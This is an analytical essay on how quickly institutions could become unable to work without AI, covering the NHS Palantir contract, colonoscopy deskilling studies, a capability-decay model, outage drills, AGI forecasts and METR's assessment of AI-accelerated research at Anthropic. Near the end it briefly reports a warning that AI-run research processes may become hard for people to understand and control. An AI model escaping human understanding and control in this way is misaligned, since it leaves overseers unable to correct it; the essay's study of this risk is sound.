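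The New Arab's *UK says to end Palantir health service contract in 2029* gives the contract's end date as March 2029, so a tender that began after September 2027 would finish after the contract expired. Even an earlier one would leave little time to move the hospitals to a replacement. The original terms would allow two more one-year extensions, to March 2031. If ministers used both, the exit would come seven years after the contract began, twice as long as in the housing case.

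Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) says in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that ministers could have acted sooner by telling Palantir at once that its contract was coming to an end. *One end date is not an exit*, by the blogger europeanpowell, reports that Foxglove also claims the contract obliges Palantir to provide up to 24 months of bridging support if it ends. If so, the NHS could have used the break clause in 2027 and kept the service running while it found a replacement.

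Leaving will get harder as more providers use the platform. In June 2026 a minister said that 168 hospital trusts had signed up (UK Parliament, *Palantir*, 2026). Many of them could still leave easily, since The Week cites a report that 52 of the 139 trusts then "live" on the platform used none of its applications. But according to another ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), every provider is expected to be using the core products by 2028/29, the last year before the planned exit.

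Other customers have left Palantir. The New Arab reports that French intelligence agencies have moved to software from a French company, and europeanpowell lists five English police forces that ended a trial. The same blog relays a Financial Times report that Britain's grid operator awarded Palantir a contract without competition, reportedly because its critical processes relied too heavily on the company's software. These cases show that supplier lock-in can become severe within a few years, but they give little reason to expect it to last for many decades. The customers that left had an alternative, and in the housing case the buyer also had the staff to build it.

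The four-month lag of open-weight models behind closed ones matters little to a buyer whose tender takes 18 months. Better and cheaper models may give the buyer more choice at the end of the tender, but they do not shorten it. Procurement rules, staff time and the fear of disruption determine how quickly buyers can switch in both British cases. A company that sells AI to governments can rely on these obstacles to slow a customer's departure, even when its technology is easy to copy.

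Neither exit involved giving up data platforms. The housing ministry replaced its platform with another and is now looking for more uses for the new one. In April 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told MPs that the NHS platform "is, and will continue to be, an important component" of patient care, and treated only the choice of supplier as open. Customers of AI services could likewise change provider every few years while fewer and fewer of them could manage without one.

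## Whether essential work could continue without AI

A hospital could manage without any AI only if it had enough other equipment and trained staff to take over the work. Equipment is easier to restore, since a hospital could buy monitors, printed forms and ordinary computers within a year or two. New staff take longer because somebody has to teach them.

Suppose a region needs 1,000 nurses who can rank patients without AI. The course takes three years, and each teacher can take ten students at a time. With 100 teachers left, the region could train all the nurses in three years. With only five, even if every graduate immediately began to teach, it would have 55 qualified people after three years and 605 after six, and would not pass 1,000 until year nine. With no teachers, it would have to start from manuals or recruit abroad. The number of remaining experts could therefore determine when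 dependence on AI becomes hard to reverse, even if every machine is replaceable.

### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills after working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 AI-free examinations from the three months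 after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, but in 22.4% of those they performed without it afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. After adjusting for age and sex, the researchers still found that the odds of detection were 31% lower. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, which would be surprising if the doctors had become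 much worse at finding adenomas. However, advanced adenomas are rare enough that a small change could go unnoticed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial of how doctors perform once AI is removed. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It recorded the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

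| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. This is some evidence against lasting loss but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also gained nothing from the software, so they may have mostly ignored it and had little to unlearn. The less experienced group did improve with AI, but its last phase came on average 17 months after its first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss. Three of its seven members performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

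Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. An eye-tracking study cited in the trial found that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. Doctors might keep this habit on days without AI and lose it a few weeks after they stop using the software altogether. That would be a short-term adjustment rather than a loss of skill, but it would still matter in a sudden outage, when the habit would be strongest.

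In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. Doctors who had started with high detection rates got better without AI, while those with low rates showed no significant change. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies but was not randomised. As in Norway, ordinary learning over the three years may have hidden some loss of skill.

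*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. A more important gap for lock-in is that none of the colonoscopy studies can show whether someone who had used AI from the first day of training could work without it. The Polish doctors had finished their training before AI arrived, the Norwegian trial required at least 100 earlier colonoscopies, and the Japanese study excluded novices.

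### Fractions and logic puzzles

Experiments on simpler tasks give clearer evidence of cause, but they cover minutes instead of years. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some online participants a chatbot to help with fraction problems. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more. Those who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

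The experiment excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass this test by copying its answers. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second version, with a final sample of 585, that tested participants' ability before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this last comparison does not prove that hints are safer.

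Participants in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) chose whether to ask for help with logic puzzles. Those who asked went on to solve 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who did not. Again, the two groups may have differed from the start.

People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so these results show that they practise less, and perhaps try less hard, just after relying on AI. The experiments were too short to show whether a nurse who relied on AI every day for ten years would lose a skill or recover it after a week of working by hand.

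### The enrichment paradox

Park and colleagues try to bridge this gap with the mathematical model that produced their estimate of centuries. In it, *H* is human capability, *D* is the share of tasks delegated to AI and *K* is the AI's own capability, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equations give the rates at which *H* and *D* change:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

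The first equation subtracts forgetting from learning. People learn at a rate α, but only on the tasks they still do themselves, so the model multiplies learning by 1 − D. They also learn faster if they already have some skill. The term ε, normally 0.01, lets them relearn from nothing with the help of schools or manuals. They forget at a rate β on the tasks they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (γ) and when others around them delegate (δ).

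The paper's main result is that a better AI can leave a society less capable. The researchers call this the "enrichment paradox", after ecological models in which extra food destabilises a population. In simulations of 100 people, average capability stays above 0.80 as long as *K* is below 0.80. It falls to 0.594 when *K* is 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. The researchers place the critical value, *K\**, at about 0.85, where capability falls fastest.

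The cliff at 0.85 appears because the simulation adds random variation, which pushes some people past a tipping point early, and their delegation then encourages others. In the equations alone, a society that does everything for itself remains stable until *K* reaches 1. Changing the model's settings moved the cliff to between about 0.82 and 0.92.

To estimate *K* for real systems, the paper divides AI scores by expert human scores on four tests: general knowledge, short programming tasks, a medical licensing exam and a bar exam. GPT-4 scored 0.86 on this measure in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 two years later. On these figures, AI would have crossed the threshold in 2023. But a medical exam covers only a small part of the work of running a ward, and the paper treats these values as upper bounds.

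### What comes from data

The forgetting rates come from measurements, but most are based on a single figure. The Polish detection rate fell by 21% of its earlier value over 12 weeks, or about 2% a week. A formula with one unknown can always be fitted to one number, so the fit is not evidence that the formula is right. If that rate continued, the doctors' detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% after a year and to little more than 1% after three, whereas the Japanese study found no decline over three years. The formula leaves out whatever doctors relearn on AI-free days, so it is a poor basis for long-range prediction.

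For pilots, the model treats a 38% failure rate on a simulator task as a 38% loss of capability. That is a bold assumption, because a pilot who narrowly fails may have lost very little capability.

A larger test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet adoption standing in for delegation to AI. The model fits the scores well with only three adjustable parameters. But curriculum changes, migration and the pandemic also affected the scores, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot establish a cause. No country withdrew internet access, so the scores provide no test of recovery.

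The threshold and the slow recovery come from the equations, not from data, and Park and colleagues are inconsistent about how long recovery takes. In the supplement, they write that a society with no capability would need about 2,000 units of time without AI to return to half capability, but in the main text they give the 77.8 units reported earlier.

Solving the first equation with the paper's values (α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01) gives a recovery time of about 92 units from zero capability, or about 78 from 1%. The figure of 2,000 units is 1/(αε), which assumes that learning stays as slow as it was at the start, but learning speeds up because each recovered skill helps people learn the next. If one unit is a month, recovery from zero takes less than eight years, rather than 167.

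At the paper's baseline rates, capability recovers somewhat faster than it is lost. Full delegation takes about 146 time units to reduce it from 80% to 1%, and practice without any AI restores it to 80% in about 105. In the model, people stay dependent mainly because AI remains better than they are, so they keep delegating. To restore the skill, a government would have to stop people from using AI for part of their work, which could be politically difficult but would not take centuries.

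The longer estimate could still hold if the learning rate were much lower. The school data gave a rate of 0.013, and if that is a yearly rate, recovery to half capability would take about 350 years. But by the same calculation, a child who arrived at school knowing no mathematics would also need 350 years to get halfway to mastery. Children need only about a decade because they start with help from teachers and textbooks. As long as these survive, ε is far larger than 0.01, and the region with 100 teachers is a better model of recovery than the region with none.

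### One day a week without AI

The paper's most practical claim is that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves "92% more capability". This figure is a relative increase, not the share of capability they keep. The table shows the simulation's predictions when *K* is 0.90.

| Tasks done without AI | Capability kept |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
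| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The simulated people start at about 0.8, so one day a week without AI leaves them with less than two-fifths of their original capability. Only the 40% requirement keeps them above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for resilience. Unreliable AI also preserves some capability, because each failure forces people to practise. Capability is 0.127 with an AI that never fails and 0.346 with one that is unavailable a quarter of the time.

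The simulation treats all practice as equally useful, but real training can concentrate on rare and dangerous cases, so a well-chosen 5% might preserve more skill than a random 20%. The Japanese result is more encouraging than the table, although the doctors worked without AI about half the time. The American aviation regulator already recommends that pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight.

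People might also use the time AI saves to get better at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. Total capability rose slightly when AI could do only one and people put the saved time into the other, but both skills collapsed once AI could do both. A nurse who stops ranking patients may spend more time examining them. That practice would help in an outage, but only until the hospital delegates the examinations to AI too.

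### When AI suddenly disappears

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT offers a test outside the laboratory. At the end of March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered restrictions on ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block also increased.

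Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used a larger sample and found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The first estimate is therefore weak evidence that programmers depended on ChatGPT. Even if the drop was real, the quick recovery is poor evidence of how quickly work would recover in 2026. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so every professional had recently worked without it, and anyone who still wanted it could use a virtual private network.

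People were using AI much more heavily by June 2026, when Anthropic suspended its two newest models, including Claude Fable 5. But customers could still switch to an older model or another company's, so the suspension mainly tested how quickly they could switch rather than whether they could work without AI.

Short outages are also misleading because people can postpone work. Suppose nurses with AI can rank 30 patients an hour, and 28 arrive. Without AI they manage 24, so the queue grows by four an hour. If the emergency department can safely hold 40 unranked patients, it can cope for ten hours. A four-hour outage would look harmless, but a twelve-hour one would put patients at risk. If the nurses later lose skill and can rank only 16 patients an hour without AI, the department can cope for only three hours and twenty minutes, yet a two-hour outage would still cause no visible harm.

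When a single hospital has an outage, its neighbours can help. A record of getting through short, local outages could therefore look reassuring for years while the capacity to survive a long, national one disappeared.

### What a drill would have to measure

A deliberate drill could test what outages don't reveal. At a minimum, it would measure how many hours a department can work safely without AI. The hospital would have to switch off every AI system that the work relies on, including the software that plans beds or summarises records, because a procedure that takes its information from another AI is not manual. The manual controls that Carnegie proposes for new plants would need the same kind of test, since they are useful only if someone on shift can operate them.

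Results under normal conditions are a poor substitute for a drill without AI. In the logic-puzzle study, participants' scores with AI were 0.22 correct items a minute higher than what they could later do alone. Drill results for recent recruits should also be reported separately. Older nurses who learned before AI arrived could keep the average respectable for years, and it could then drop sharply as they retire.

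A single day is long enough to measure speed easily but too short to measure errors well. By a standard statistical calculation, a hospital would need about 800 examinations before and 800 after to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%. A hospital that did 20 examinations on one AI-free day a month would need more than three years to complete the second set. Hospitals would have to pool their results or use recorded cases with known answers. The Polish and Japanese centres unintentionally came close to running such a drill, because their doctors regularly worked without AI and recorded what they found.

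Safe hours show whether a hospital could survive a sudden failure, but a planned exit depends more on retraining time, because the AI can keep running while staff learn. The hospital could measure that time by training people who have never ranked patients by hand and recording how long they take to do it as well as the older nurses. It would also have to count its teachers and check how soon they will retire. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that preparations for recovery begin before a failure. If retraining takes three years and the last teachers will leave in five, the hospital has at most two years to start a course that they could finish teaching.

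## How soon capable AI arrives and how fast it spreads

How long hospitals have to start such a course depends partly on when AI can do nearly all of their staff's mental work and partly on how quickly they hand that work over to AI. Forecasts of when AI will be that capable range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that spread reflects disagreement, and some arises because forecasters are predicting different milestones.

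### The forecasts and their definitions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, starts its forecast with the automation of programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the term "automated coder" for the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

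Kokotajlo's forecast relied heavily on time horizons, a measure of AI progress from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kokotajlo thought that an automated coder would need a horizon of one year, down from his earlier estimate of three years, and that horizons were doubling every four months. In May, METR estimated a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. If a working year has 2,000 hours, that horizon would have to double about 9.3 times to reach one year. At four months per doubling, this would take until mid-2029, so the doublings would have to speed up to reach one year by mid-2028.

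Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite time horizon (the length of tasks an AI can complete) corresponds to an automated coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. In August, their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

In November they brought their forecasts forward much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that point a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that a superhuman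 AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

As of late July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and a more demanding "general" AI in October 2032. The second milestone requires some physical work, such as assembling a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey in April and May 2026, gives a much later date. The institute defined AGI as commercially available AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters,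 people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. However, the panel may have been too cautious about recent progress. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and Mythos had almost reached that before the survey closed.

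| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
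| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | 2050, if before 2100 |

AI could reach any of these milestones before society depends on it. A company could have an automated coder while still employing engineers who can write code by hand, because the definition requires only that the company would mind losing the AI more than losing the engineers. An AI that cost five times as much as a nurse could count as AGI, but hospitals might have no reason to buy it.

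### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The main reason for the November forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models.

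The blogger Zvi quotes their conclusions at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. An index of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

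METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that about 80% of the present speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. The timing fits, since the speed-up began around October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models became able to program on their own for hours, though METR thinks other causes also played a large part at the start.

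Anthropic's own figures suggest the same. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, but by August it did about a quarter, under human supervision. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and staff may be overestimating.

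Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research could still be only about twice as fast. Suppose researchers spend half of a project on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 54% of its former time, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic has also said that it has reached a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is a year in which the company makes two years' worth of its normal progress, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company announced this in a filing on 10 November, based on what it expects from future models. According to a document dated the day before, its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

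The acceleration may have started earlier than Anthropic reported. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first released model that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

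Outsiders cannot check most of METR's case, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Ord interprets the published test scores differently. Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores are just the part of the evidence METR could publish. He may be right, but then anyone outside METR and Anthropic has to trust METR's judgement.

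METR's finding also covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a correct answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such tests exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary, messy work. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmark forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast.

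This is good evidence against using time horizons to measure what AI can do in a hospital or an office, but weaker evidence against METR's conclusion about Anthropic, since Naam had little or no comparable data from that company. METR also acknowledges, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

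### One doubling and a self-sustaining loop

Faster research could lead to ever faster research, but it doesn't have to. In Rodriguez's example, AI that makes two years of progress in one year might make the next two years' worth in six months, and the next in three. If each step takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes 24 months. If each takes 90% as long, the series takes ten years. If each takes longer than the last because good ideas become harder to find, the acceleration dies away.

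Anthropic has completed roughly one such step. This shows how long the first step took, but not the ratio between steps, which determines whether the loop sustains itself. METR looked for shortages of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that might slow progress within 12 months, and found no convincing evidence of any. But its view changed several times as it received more information, so it may have missed some shortages.

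AI development also still needs people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR understood AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Staff described early signs that this might change soon.

The AI Futures Project's record is a reason to be cautious about its latest dates. Its scenario *AI 2027* described a rapid takeoff in AI during that year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and a preliminary update in July raised this to 75%. In November the group estimated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons use different measures, so both may be right, but the group's latest view depends heavily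 on a single report whose main evidence is secret. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes the danger just as seriously but thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

AI companies may be among the first organisations unable to work without AI. Anthropic warns in its filing that as Claude does more of its research, the company may lose sight of some processes, which could then become difficult for any person or group to understand and control. Most other employers would have much less work to take back from AI.

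### Use, reliance and inability to stop

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate of six points a year, the share would pass 90% in a little over 11 years.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

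Counts of weekly users measure how many people use AI, but not how much each person uses it. A nurse who asks a chatbot to reword one letter a week counts the same as one who consults it about every patient. These figures are not interchangeable, and none of them measures lock-in.

An organisation uses AI if AI handles some of its work. It relies on AI once it has arranged its work around it, so that stopping would raise costs or lower quality. That reliance becomes functional dependence once the organisation is unable to stop.

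In a hypothetical region with 100 hospitals, 80 use AI for something, 30 use it to rank patients and have cut their staff accordingly, and four no longer employ anyone who can rank patients without it. Over the next 20 years, the number using AI could stay at 80 while the number with no one able to rank patients without it rises from four to 60, as older nurses retire. A survey of how many hospitals use AI would show no change during the years when dependence grew fastest.

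Profits are also a poor guide. If every hospital saves 5% by using AI and competition forces them all to cut prices by the same amount, none earns more, but a hospital that stopped using AI would lose money. McKinsey's flat profit figure might mean that companies have barely changed how they work, or that the gains have gone to their customers. The number of staff who can still do the work without AI would be more informative.

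### Adding up the years

A rough date for the start of functional dependence is the year capable AI is forecast to arrive, plus the years it takes to become embedded in essential work, plus the years until the fallback capacity has decayed.

| Case | AI arrives | Years to embed | Years for fallback to decay | Hard to reverse from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2030 | 5 | 5 | 2040 |
| Fast, but AI arrives later | 2050 | 5 | 5 | 2060 |
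| Fast, but slow to embed and decay | 2030 | 45 | 30 | 2105 |
| Slow | 2050 | 45 | 30 | 2125 |

The inputs are illustrative. The 2030 arrival date falls between the November forecasts and Metaculus's later date for general AI, and 2050 is the expert panel's conditional median. The 45 years match Comin and Hobijn's average adoption lag, although embedding a technology can take longer than first adopting it. If careers last 40 years and workers are spread evenly across them, three-quarters of a workforce would retire within 30 years. The fast case assumes that hospitals adopt AI about as quickly as countries adopted the internet, then immediately close their manual courses and lose their last teachers five years later.

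Starting from the fast case, a later arrival date alone delays lock-in by 20 years. Slower embedding and slower loss of skill together delay it by 65 years, 40 from the first and 25 from the second. Two people who expect lock-in around 2040 and 2125 may therefore disagree more about hospitals, employers and training than about when AGI arrives. The November forecasts make little difference, because an arrival in 2027 instead of 2030 only moves the fast case from 2040 to 2037.

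Different inputs could reverse the result. The expert panel's median estimate implies a 20% chance that most members will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AI arrived in 2100 and the other stages were fast, the lock-in date would be 2110, 70 years later than in the fast case.

The sum also applies only to dependence that builds up through ordinary adoption. A ruler who wanted an AGI-enforced constitution would not need to wait for institutions such as hospitals to adopt AI, so whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050 matters far more in that case.

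### Where the sum can mislead

The stages overlap in practice because nurses begin to lose skills before the last hospital has adopted AI. If the 30 years of decay in the slow case began 20 years after AI arrived, they would end in 2100 instead of 2125.

Dependence can also begin long before AGI. A triage service, for example, only needs to rank patients well. If existing technology is good enough for that, the count starts in 2026 and ends in 2036 with the fast stages or 2101 with the slow ones. The date of AGI then doesn't affect the estimate, though it would still affect how many other kinds of work AI could take over.

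Adding the stages assumes they are independent, but more capable AI might reduce the time needed to embed it. For example, it could convert a hospital's records, connect its software and teach its staff to use the new system. AI that arrived early would then also tend to spread fast, and the arrival date would matter more than the table suggests.

Fast progress could also lead to a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A two-year delay would move every date in the table by only two years, unless hospitals used the time to reopen manual courses, which could add many more years to the last stage.

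Finally, the sum gives a date only if society never reverses course. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a scandal, a new law or a long outage leads hospitals to rebuild their manual procedures for good. The chance that dependence becomes hard to reverse is then 82% in the fast case, which takes ten years from the arrival of AI, and only 22% in the slow case, which takes 75 years. Slow adoption would therefore make lock-in less likely as well as later, as long as people could still reverse course throughout those years.
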